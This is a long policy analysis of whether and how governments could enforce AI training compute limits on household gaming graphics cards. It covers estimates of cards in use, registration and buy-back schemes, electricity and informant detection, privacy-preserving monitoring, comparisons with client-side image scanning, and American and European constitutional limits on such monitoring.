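Manufacturers shipped roughly 230 million desktop graphics cards between the start of 2021 and September 2026, based on estimates from the market-research company Jon Peddie Research, with a rough figure for 2023. Shipments were about 49 million in 2021 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low*) and 44 million in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share*, 2026). PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) cautions that shipped cards have not necessarily been sold, and questions the quality of the data.

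Some of those cards have since gone out of use. Peddie forecasts in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that 193 million will be in use in 2030. At about 40 million new cards a year, this implies that a card stays in use for about five years and that today's stock is also near 190 million. Laptops would add a lot to this total. In July 2026, the laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 4060 was as common as the desktop version among players on the games service Steam, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026).

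Most of these cards are far slower than an RTX 5090. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* reports that the most common model in the same survey was the RTX 3060, with 3.7 percent of users. The RTX 3060 has about an eighth of the RTX 5090's training speed. The survey also found 16 gigabytes of graphics memory in 26 percent of systems, but HotHardware suspects that many of these have no separate graphics card and use the computer's ordinary memory for graphics.

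If the average card were as fast as an RTX 3060, the 190 million together would equal nearly 5 million H100s. Companies had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different number formats. Most of the world's AI computing power is in data centres, but homes contain a large amount that nobody tracks.

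### How long would the old cards matter?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's data-centre chips typically last three to six years. Gaming cards usually work fewer hours a day, so many probably last longer. People often replace them because new games run badly on them, then store the still-working card or give it to a relative.

If every new card had a perfect training limit from now on, and a fifth of the remaining old cards went out of use each year, about 62 million old cards would be left after five years and 20 million after ten. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, then after ten years a single RTX 5090 running for a year could match a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

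Few of the 20 million would be that fast, but one more year of threefold progress would bring the RTX 3090, the top gaming card of 2020, to the same point. Small memories would limit most old cards for longer than their speed would.

People may also replace their cards more slowly. In *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) blames rising memory prices for the latest fall in shipments and forecasts only 33.6 million cards in 2028. People keep old cards when new ones are expensive, and a limit that made new cards less useful would give them another reason to.

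### What can an authority learn from silence?

Remote attestation can keep a computer off a network, but it cannot locate a computer that never tries to connect or stop it from calculating. When a known device does not report, the authority cannot tell whether it is training a model, switched off, broken or discarded. If cards stay in use for five years on average, owners retire more than 100,000 of them every day.

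A government could penalize owners by telling internet providers to refuse service to any computer that did not report. Most homes connect through a single router, so the provider would need a trustworthy report from every device behind it. The rule would cut off millions of people whose computers are too old to report, including some who need them for school, work or banking.

Refusing service would do little to stop someone training a model on one card, because training needs no internet connection once the data is on the computer. A year's training on an RTX 5090 would use about 100 billion tokens of text, or roughly 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Refusing service would be more useful against volunteers who link their computers over the internet, since they cannot work together offline.

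### Registration and buy-backs

An authority could ask owners to register their old cards or sell them to the government. Gun laws give some idea of how many owners might respond. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons after the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019 and paid owners to hand them in. By the deadline that December, it had collected about 56,000. Nobody knew how many of the banned guns existed, because the country licensed gun owners without registering most of their guns. A gun owners' group put the total at about 170,000, which would mean owners handed in about a third. Lower estimates imply much better compliance.

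New York did worse with registration. A 2013 law required people to register the assault weapons they already owned, and by mid-2015 they had registered about 44,000. A gun-industry group had estimated that the state had nearly a million, which would put compliance below 5 percent. The group opposed such laws, so its estimate deserves some caution.

Owners of graphics cards might be more cooperative, because few of them see a card as protection against criminals or the state, but many people don't know which card is in the family computer. A worldwide register meant to cover 190 million cards would miss about 127 million if a third of owners complied, and 1.9 million even if 99 percent did. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger from AI chips depends on how many are unmonitored, however small their share of the total.

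A buy-back would be expensive but not impossible. At $300 a card, buying all 190 million would cost $57 billion. The whole market for new cards was worth $51.8 billion in 2021, a year of shortages and high prices, according to GraphicSpeak's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021*. A flat price would attract the oldest and slowest cards first, and the government would have to pay much more for the faster cards that matter most.

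Scher and colleagues also suggest that owners could keep their AI chips but house them in a monitored facility, perhaps with cheap electricity as an incentive. This could suit a small company. Gamers would have to stream their games over the internet, as some already do, but the delay spoils fast games.

A register would also go out of date. The draft treaty counts a broken AI chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Under the same rule, households would need a certificate for around 38 million discarded graphics cards a year. Without the rule, the register would fill with cards that no longer existed, and someone could keep a card while claiming to have thrown it away.

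Better chips would not completely remove the need for a register. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that if inspectors must physically check devices, they need a list of owners and locations, even when the devices are designed to keep the owner's work private.

Registration at resale would be less of a burden, because most owners would never have to do anything. It could reveal someone buying dozens of used cards. Scher and colleagues propose sting operations for the same purpose, in which police pose as buyers or sellers of AI chips. Neither method would reveal a person who kept the card they already had.

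### Would a training run show up on an electricity bill?

An RTX 5090 draws less than half as much power as a portable heater. The table compares the card with typical loads in an American home, though appliances and habits vary a lot.

| Load | Power while running | Use in a day | Energy in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 training a model | 575 W | 24 hours | 13.8 kWh |
| RTX 5090 playing games | Up to 575 W | 3 hours | Up to 1.7 kWh |
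| Portable heater | 1,500 W | 8 hours | 12 kWh |
| Electric water heater | 4,500 W | 2.5 hours | 11 kWh |
| Charging an electric car after 40 miles | 7,200 W | 1.7 hours | 12 kWh |
| Central air conditioning | 3,000 W | 8 hours | 24 kWh |
| Whole home, on average | 1,200 W | 24 hours | 29 kWh |

The rest of the computer would add perhaps 200 watts. Even so, a year-long training run would raise a household's electricity bill by not much more than charging an electric car would.

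The steadiness of the load is more unusual than its size. Most homes use little power at four in the morning, so a home whose use never fell below 600 watts could stand out in smart meter data. But pool pumps, dehumidifiers, large aquariums and medical equipment can also run all night. Suppose 2 percent of America's 130 million households had such a load for innocent reasons, and another 1,000 households were training prohibited models. The authority would have about 2.6 million homes to investigate, and only about one in 2,600 would be guilty.

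Police have already used electricity records in this way. For about a decade, Sacramento's public electricity company told them which homes used a lot of power so they could look for cannabis farms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation counted more than 33,000 such tips. A cannabis farm with a dozen 1,000-watt lamps is much easier to notice than one graphics card. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring as useful only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

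### Informants and searches

Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably agree to a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. They suggest that leaders could present reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. A secret government project needs many workers, any of whom might talk, but someone training a model alone at home may have told nobody. The people most likely to know would be family or housemates.

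A hotline would also attract mistaken reports. If one household in 10,000 were wrongly reported each year, American officials would receive 13,000 false tips. Even if the courts allowed a search, checking a tip could be slow, because the inspector would usually find a gaming computer, which is legal and common, and would have to examine its files to learn what it had been used for.

For these reasons, an authority would have a much better chance of catching people who collect many cards than people who use one. Scher and colleagues rate 11 methods for finding hidden chips within a country. They rate four as very useful for finding clusters of 16 H100-equivalents: compulsory reporting, compensation, sting operations and watching the black market. They rate none as even somewhat useful for finding a single H100-equivalent, let alone a gaming card.

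Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, and warns that the wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. Gaming cards are already widespread. Controls on new cards could stop the number of uncontrolled cards from growing, but each year of delay adds another 30 to 40 million.

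## Can devices be monitored without exposing what people do on them?

To enforce a compute limit, an authority needs to know only whether anyone has used a given computer to break the limit. The monitors described so far would collect far more. Reading nine GPU counters once a second, as Rahman and Tajdari did in their tests, would produce about 284 million numbers a year for each card, enough to show when its owner sleeps. A monthly yes-or-no report would produce twelve answers a year.

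Ben Garfinkel, who has studied privacy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that information tends to be "lumpy". A guard who wants to know whether a backpack contains a bomb normally has to open it and see everything else inside. A bomb-sniffing dog lets the guard find out without seeing the other contents. Chip designers and cryptographers have methods that might make it possible to check one fact about a computer without exposing everything else on it.

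### Decisions made on the device

The most private system would send no information off the device. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing their security processor in one enclosure with an AI chip and its memory. The processor would check everything that went in or out and block work that broke the rules, such as a training run above a set number of FLOP. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would wipe its secret keys and permanently disable the chip. The device would send information out only with its owner's permission and could work offline.

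Checking a simple rule should take little extra computation. The main expense is the hardware, and Petrie and colleagues do not yet know whether they can make it secure enough without raising the chip's price or slowing it down too much.

Owners would also have to trust whoever writes the rules. The chip might stop working unless it received an update about every three months, so an owner could not avoid a stricter rule just by refusing updates. The owner could still switch to the permanent basic rules described earlier, which might limit only the size of clusters. That limit makes sense for data centres, but once a single gaming card was enough for prohibited training, anyone could switch to the basic rules and carry it out.

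### Reports limited to a total

A trustworthy meter could instead report how much computation a card had done. A yearly total would show how heavily someone used the card, but not when or for what. Daily totals would reveal much more about the owner's habits. Less frequent reports protect privacy better, but a prohibited month-long run could finish long before a yearly report was due.

The authority also needs to add up the totals from all the cards each person owns. Secure multiparty computation lets separate organisations calculate a result together without seeing the data. Suppose the limit is 26 units of computation, and someone's desktop has done 15 units and their laptop 9. All sums keep only the last three digits, so 1,015 counts as 15.

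1. The desktop picks a random number, 730, and sends it to server A. It sends 285 to server B, because 730 + 285 = 1,015.
2. The laptop picks 412 for server A and sends 597 to server B, because 412 + 597 = 1,009.
3. Server A adds its numbers and gets 142. Server B gets 882.
4. The servers combine their answers: 142 + 882 = 1,024, which counts as 24.

The owner is under the limit, and neither server has learned how much either computer did. With a few more steps, the servers could check whether the total exceeded 26 without learning that it was 24. The extra computation is trivial for a single sum like this.

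The method protects privacy as long as at least one server follows the rules and does not share its numbers. If one government runs both servers, the owner has no protection from that government. The authority must trust the meters, because the calculation hides false numbers as well as true ones. It also needs a register of who owns each device.

Estonian researchers have used multiparty computation to study whether students with jobs are less likely to graduate, combining education ministry and tax authority records without either agency having to hand its records over. Garfinkel also describes a proposal for catching a bank robber from phone records, in which the police would learn only which numbers made calls near every robbery. A compute regulator could similarly compare a shop's list of GPU buyers with an electricity company's list of homes with a constant load. The regulator would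 see only the homes on both lists, but most of the people living in them would be innocent.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it or anything else. An honest person can always produce a convincing proof, and a cheat has almost no chance of producing one for a false statement.

To enforce a compute limit, the GPU's meter could sign a commitment to its reading, which works like a number in a sealed envelope. The owner cannot change the number, and nobody else can read it. The owner would then prove that the number is below the limit without revealing it, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second. Some commitments can be added together while still sealed, so an owner could also prove that the total for several cards was low enough.

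However, this adds little if the authority already trusts the meter, since the meter could compare the total with the limit and sign the result itself. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful if an owner could use them to show what a computer had been doing, for example that a month of heavy work was animation and not training. But these proofs take far longer to produce than the work they verify. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo published a method that took up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed one piece of text correctly. A GPU can do the same processing in less than a second. If a proof took a thousand times as long as the work, the student's four-hour training run from the earlier example would need more than five months of proving.

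Such a proof also could not show that the computer had done nothing else. An owner could prove that one job was harmless and leave out a prohibited one, so the authority would still need a meter to account for all the card's work.

| Method | What the authority learns | Extra computation | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip enforces the limit | Nothing | Little | The sealed hardware and the people who sign its updates |
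| The chip reports a total | How heavily the owner used it | Little | The meter and its keys |
| Separate servers add up totals | Whether one person's total passed the limit | Little for sums, much more for complex analysis | The meters, the register of owners and at least one server |
| Proof about a metered total | Whether the total passed the limit | Under a second | The meter and the cryptography |
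| Proof of what a program did | Whether that job was permitted | Perhaps a thousand times the original work or more | The cryptography, and a meter to show that no job is missing |

### The case for optimism

Garfinkel thinks the history of privacy is better than people usually suppose. In pre-industrial villages, families often slept in one room and neighbours knew each other's business. Technology has since given people more privacy from those around them, but it has also let governments and companies learn much more about everyone. He thinks AI has probably made this second trend worse so far, partly because it can infer a great deal from a little data.

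Garfinkel hopes that AI will eventually do work that now requires people to read private records, and that multiparty computation will let it do so without anyone collecting the records in readable form. Airport body scanners took a step in this direction when their software began replacing nearly naked images of passengers with a cartoon outline that showed only where a weapon might be. Garfinkel stresses that multiparty computation was still far too slow for most uses when he gave the talk, and that nobody knew how fast it could become.

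He distinguishes between institutions learning about people to provide a service and doing so to gain power over them, and concentrates on the first. Better cryptography would make dishonest excuses for collecting data less convincing, but a government that wanted the data for its own purposes could refuse to use the private method.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some future technologies might make very intensive surveillance necessary. Nielsen dislikes the idea but asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" might be possible. To be beneficial, a system would have to suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now, with many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, some mathematical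 and others practical safeguards.

Nielsen is encouraged that governments have designed surveillance so badly, because it leaves many improvements to try. They have rarely allowed much outside oversight, divided the work among bodies with different motives, or faced effective competition. Apple has more information about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about a typical citizen, yet he finds that Apple and other technology companies have done surprisingly little harm with the information they hold.

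The comparison with Apple only weakly supports compulsory monitoring. As Nielsen acknowledges, Apple doesn't have life-and-death power over him, and a customer who distrusts the company can buy another phone. He proposes no design, suspects there are other solutions, and is uneasy about giving more power to the people who build technology.

### Apple's attempt to reveal one fact

Apple came close to deploying a system of this kind in August 2021, when it announced a plan to find images of child sexual abuse on iPhones. The system would have used client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, cannot prevent this scanning because it happens before the message is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

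The phone would have calculated a perceptual hash of each photo it was about to upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Unlike the hashes used in attestation, a perceptual hash stays nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the photo. The phone would have compared this hash with those supplied by child-protection organisations for known abuse images, then attached an encrypted voucher containing the result and a small copy of the photo.

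Apple could not have opened any of the vouchers until an account had about 30 matches. Each match would have supplied one point on a mathematical curve that contained the key. It takes two points to determine a straight line, but this curve required 30, and 29 would have revealed nothing about the key. After the thirtieth match, an Apple employee would have looked at small copies of the matching photos before reporting the account. Users could have avoided the scan by turning off photo uploads.

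Security researchers and privacy groups objected strongly. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the hash function from Apple's software and made unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and had abandoned it by December 2022 (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). The company later said that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

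Abelson, Anderson and 12 colleagues, several of them leading cryptographers, made a similar argument in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). They say Apple used some of the best people in the field but still did not achieve a secure and trustworthy design. Unlike antivirus software, which scans a device for the user's benefit, client-side scanning works against the user. Only policy would stop a government from adding other pictures to the list, and a software update could extend the search to text or speech. Because the scanner would search everyone's devices without a warrant or any suspicion, Abelson and colleagues consider it bulk interception, even if most people's data never left their phones.

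They also warn about outsiders and dishonest insiders. A foreign intelligence service could infiltrate the organisation that maintains the list. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, by using its trusted update server to send out an altered version of the app. Criminals or hostile states could try the same with a scanner installed on every phone.

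### The European Union's scanning rules

In 2022, the European Commission proposed compulsory detection of child abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. In November 2025, the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a critic quoted by Tsai.

A temporary EU law still lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Yubo currently do so. In July 2026 the EU extended the law until 2028, with encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

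Negotiators have not agreed on permanent rules. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for attempts by adults to groom children, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The European Parliament wants to allow only searches for known images, aimed at particular suspects and approved in advance. After talks on 29 September, the Council's presidency said it had no mandate to accept targeted orders for private messages (Alexandersson, *Chat Control 2*, 2026).

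The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the rules on voluntary scanning. But a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which holds the presidency, has proposed removing their express protection. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The talks had not produced a deal by 2 December and were due to finish on 8 December. Breyer, who campaigns against the plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter opposing them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy.

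### How a FLOP meter compares with a scanner

A meter would collect much less data than a scanner, but owners would have some of the same reasons to distrust it, because both put a state monitoring device inside private property.

| | Client-side image scanner | FLOP meter |
|---|---|---|
| What it processes | Photos, and potentially messages | A count of operations |
| What triggers an alarm | Matches with a list that the public cannot check | A total above a published number |
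| What an update could change | The list, or the kinds of content searched | The limit, and in some designs what the device records |
| What an inspector examines after an alarm | The matching images | Programs, models and data that might explain the total |

A published compute limit is easier for the public to scrutinise than a list of image hashes. Anyone can read a limit of 10^22 FLOP and object if a government lowers it, but only a few organisations can check which pictures the hashes came from.

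The hardware determines how far an update could extend the monitoring. A fixed circuit that only counts operations could not be updated to read photos. The security processor that Petrie and colleagues propose is programmable and has access to all data entering and leaving the chip. This lets it enforce more precise rules, but a malicious update could turn it into a content scanner. Publishing the code and requiring several parties to sign each update would make that harder. For home computers, a fixed counter with an adjustable limit would be safer, even though it could not distinguish AI training from gaming.

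Abelson and colleagues say that a detection system should fail in a way that is safe for its users, but a strict compute limit would require the opposite. If the meter broke or an update did not arrive, the chip would have to stop or the authority would have to investigate, because otherwise an offender could break the meter on purpose.

After an alarm, the compute meter could be more intrusive than Apple's photo-scanning system. Apple's reviewers would have seen only small copies of the matching photos. A high FLOP total does not identify a particular file, so an inspector would have to search for whatever produced it, which might be an animator's unreleased film or someone's conversations with a private chatbot. The cryptography would protect people only while their totals stayed below the limit.

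## Would constitutions and human-rights law allow compulsory monitoring?

Courts have never ruled on a compute limit for personal computers. Judging by their decisions on phones, heat sensors and location records, American and European judges would probably let a government require new graphics cards to be slow at training AI. They would be much more sceptical of compulsory reports on how people use computers at home. Inspectors would normally need a judge's approval and evidence pointing to a particular home before they could search it and read the files on its computers.

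### Searches under the American constitution

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. To search a home, officials normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the home contains evidence of a crime. Officials don't need a warrant for actions that aren't legally a "search", so many cases depend on what counts as one.

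Officials conduct a search if they physically intrude on a person's body, home, papers or belongings to get information, or if they invade privacy that people can reasonably expect. The second test matters for monitoring because a computer can send a report without anyone entering the house.

The closest case on sensors is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents pointed a heat camera at a house in Oregon and found that part of the garage was unusually warm from the lamps Danny Kyllo was using to grow cannabis. The camera could not show people or objects, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agents had conducted a search. The majority reasoned that every detail inside a home is private. The ruling covers devices that the general public does not use, and heat cameras are now cheap phone accessories. Even so, a second-by-second record of a GPU's activity would reveal far more about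 a household than a warm garage did.

In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its electricity meters recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because the city's electricity company collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the company took readings more often or if the police could easily get them. A compute monitor could take more frequent readings than the meters did, and the police could have easy access to them.

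A government might argue that people accept a meter when they buy a card containing one. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), drug agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether before a suspect received it. The Supreme Court held that handing over the can was lawful, but that monitoring the beeper inside a private house was a search. By the same reasoning, a government could more easily defend putting a meter in every card than reading the meters.

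The government's case would be stronger if the card reported only violations. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that letting a trained dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because the dog would reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. A signal sent only when an owner had certainly broken the limit might not count as a search either. Workload classifiers are much too inaccurate to provide such a signal, and a raw FLOP count includes legal uses such as games. The Court also held in 2013 that police had conducted a search when they brought a drug dog onto a suspect's porch, so the *Caballes* rule is weaker at a home.

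An inspector would have to read files to find out what had produced a high compute total. *Riley v. California* (2014) held that police generally need a warrant to look through an arrested person's phone, though they may empty that person's pockets without one. The unanimous Court pointed out that a phone can hold millions of pages of text; a home computer can hold much more.

### Data held by companies

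Under a rule from the 1970s, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, such as the numbers they dial or their bank records. A regulator might try to use this rule by having a GPU maker collect usage data and then asking the company for it.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the rule. Police had obtained 127 days of phone-company records showing roughly where a robbery suspect had been, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a search. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that holding to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to get Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. They narrowed the list in stages until Google identified three people, including Okello Chatrie.

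The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices, said people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The government had argued that police had taken too little data for the Fourth Amendment to apply. The Court replied that, where the amendment applies, it does so regardless of the quality or quantity of the information. A regulator therefore could not rely on the argument that a usage report contains only one number.

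Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location history, but the Court did not think he had given up his rights by doing so. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, often warning that their devices would not work correctly without it. The owner of a GPU that ran only if it sent reports would have even less choice.

But location data is unusually revealing, and *Chatrie* still distinguishes it from phone numbers and bank records. A cloud company's bill for GPU time looks more like a bank record. If small buyers had to rent computing time, as Barnett suggests, the government could probably find out how much they used more easily than if they owned the hardware. Files they stored with the cloud company would have a better claim to protection, because *Chatrie* compares location history to emails, documents and photographs that people regard as their own.

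The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the justices did not decide whether the warrant in the case was valid. This matters for compute limits because a regulator looking for 1,000 offenders among 100 million computers would want to start with everyone's data and narrow it down, much as the police did in Virginia. A judge may be unable to authorise that if the constitution requires specific suspicion of each person whose data the government collects.

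### Searches without a warrant

Courts sometimes allow searches without individual suspicion if the government has a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. In 1989, for example, the Supreme Court upheld drug and alcohol tests for railway workers after serious accidents. In 2001 it rejected a South Carolina hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine, because the hospital had worked closely with the police and used the threat of arrest to push patients into treatment.

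A compute regulator would say it wanted to prevent a catastrophe, not to put people in prison. Judges would be more likely to believe this if an alarm only disabled the GPU and prosecutors could never use the data. They would also want evidence of the danger. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for political candidates partly because the state had shown no real problem with drug use among them. Dangerous AI training on home computers would be harder to show than drug use, because the government would be trying to stop the first case and would have no earlier ones to point to.

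Officials may also inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed this at a Brooklyn junkyard that might have been handling stolen cars. Such inspections are lawful only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections are necessary, and the law gives owners notice and limits inspectors' discretion.

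*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the warrant exception for closely regulated industries narrow. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, so police had to give their owners a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before making them hand over guest records. Chip factories and large AI data centres might become a fifth industry if a legislature regulated them closely because of the danger. Owning a gaming computer does not make someone part of a regulated industry, and the exception has never covered ordinary homes.

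Bank reporting may be a better precedent for regulators. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld rules requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, even without suspicion of a crime. A yearly report of GPU use above a high threshold would be similar. But Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Lowering the compute threshold would extend the reports to more private activity.

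### Code, speech and treaties

The First Amendment's protection of speech matters most for the draft treaty's restrictions on research into better algorithms. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption programs as weapons and required a licence to export them. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the rules. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, because the court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

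*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. A law professor wanted to put encryption code on his website, and another federal appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that what code does affects how far the government may regulate it. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because of what the program did.

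Running a training program on a GPU is legally easier to restrict than publishing the program. A FLOP limit applies to a weather model and a political chatbot alike, so courts would probably treat it as a rule about conduct that affects speech incidentally. The government would still have to show an important interest and avoid burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing an efficient training method would be much harder to defend, even though stopping such methods from spreading might make monitoring homes unnecessary.

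A treaty could not remove these protections. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarice Covert, who had killed her husband, an American airman, at a base in England. A military court had tried her without a jury under an agreement with Britain. The main opinion stated that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the constitution. A treaty can give Congress power over a subject that states would otherwise control, as the Court decided in a 1920 case about migratory birds, but it cannot authorize unreasonable searches.

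The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one country demand an inspection in another, but allows the inspected country to take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and seizures. A compute treaty could include the same clause, though China might object if American judges could refuse an inspection.

### State laws on a right to compute

Some American states have considered giving computer owners more protection. Governor Greg Gianforte signed Montana's law, the first of its kind, on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when the government restricts owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes and so infringes people's rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill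 a compelling government interest". That interest must be of the highest order in protecting the public, and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it.

MultiState describes this as strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts normally apply. Preventing human extinction would surely be a compelling interest, but the state would have to show that its restriction was necessary. A threshold low enough to cover gaming cards would no longer spare individual researchers, so the state would lose a good argument that the limit was narrowly tailored.

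Montana's Right to Compute Act would be less of an obstacle than its name suggests. It binds state and local government and says that it does not override federal law. It is also an ordinary law, so the legislature can change it or pass a more specific law that conflicts with it. And it protects only computing for lawful purposes. If Montana made training above a certain size illegal, officials would argue that the Act no longer protected it.

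Its wording also fits a speed cap better than monitoring, because a chip that cannot train AI plainly restricts what owners can do, while a silent usage report restricts nothing by itself. The Fourth Amendment, by contrast, limits the collection of information but leaves the government fairly free to regulate products that collect none.

Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for these laws, would count it as an infringement if the government told a family that its home server was too powerful to run without special approval. They argue that the state should punish harmful conduct instead of regulating computing power. Punishment would come too late if the harm were a catastrophe.

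The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for conservative state politicians, offers a model *Right to Compute Act* with almost the same wording as Montana's law. It has spread slowly. Gizmodo reports that a bill in Idaho failed in committee and that South Dakota was considering one. New Hampshire's bill did not become law after the Senate voted on it in May 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators there had already rejected a constitutional amendment in January, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The amendment would have been more powerful than the bill because it would have bound the legislature itself.

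The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was still in a House committee in March 2026. Ohio's bill had passed its committee but not the full House by August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page. The bill would restrict state agencies and local governments, but not the legislature. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2026) records an amendment that changed "preventing and remediating" to "remediating" in one part of the bill. A compute limit is meant to prevent harm, so it would fit poorly with laws that favour remedies over prevention.

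### Privacy and proportionality in Europe

European courts spend less time on what counts as a search. They treat most official collection of personal data as an interference with privacy and then ask whether the government can justify it. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, requires three things:

- **Legality.** The law must be public and clear enough for people to know when the state may interfere, and must protect them against arbitrary use.
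- **Necessity.** The measure must serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and meet a pressing social need.
- **Proportionality.** The benefit must justify the harm to people's rights, and a government should not use a severe measure if a milder one would work as well.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar test. Technical weaknesses in home monitoring would therefore weaken the legal case for it. If an offender can keep an old card offline, a government will struggle to show why it needs reports from 100 million other people. If redesigned chips would prevent the same training, that would also be a reason to reject the reporting requirement.

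Germany's Constitutional Court gives computers particularly strong protection. In February 2008 it struck down a law that let the intelligence service of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, secretly break into computers over the internet. The judges recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, because a personal computer can reveal a great deal about its owner's life. The state may secretly break into a computer only if facts point to a concrete danger to something exceptionally important, such as human life or the existence of the state, and a judge must normally approve the intrusion in advance.

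The court held that an outsider interferes with the right to a computer's integrity by gaining access that would let them use its functions or stored data, because the main technical barrier to spying is then gone. A programmable security processor that accepts compulsory government updates could be challenged on this ground even if it never sent a report. A fixed speed limit would be much less open to this challenge, because nobody could use it to enter the system.

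The EU Court of Justice's rulings on compulsory monitoring have mainly concerned phone and internet records. In 2014 it struck down an EU directive that required companies to keep such records on everyone for at least six months. In 2016 it rejected general retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime, because nearly everyone affected had no connection with a crime. Compulsory logs of everyone's GPU use would face the same criticism.

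Two later decisions help governments. In 2020 the court allowed general data retention for a limited time when a country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. In 2024 it let France keep internet addresses to identify people suspected of online piracy, provided that companies stored different kinds of data strictly apart so nobody could reconstruct a person's private life. A yearly total of computation, with no record of times or programs, would fit the 2024 exception better than continuous readings.

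*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) came before the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, after Russia ordered the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could not do this without weakening encryption for all its users. The court ruled unanimously that Russia's law was disproportionate. A compute meter would not have to access encrypted messages, but the judgment would be a serious problem for any monitor whose master key or update channel could expose everyone's computer. The EU's unresolved dispute over scanning private messages may produce closer precedents.

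However, in a 2021 case against the United Kingdom, the court accepted that countries may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start. It found that the British system had lacked some of these safeguards.

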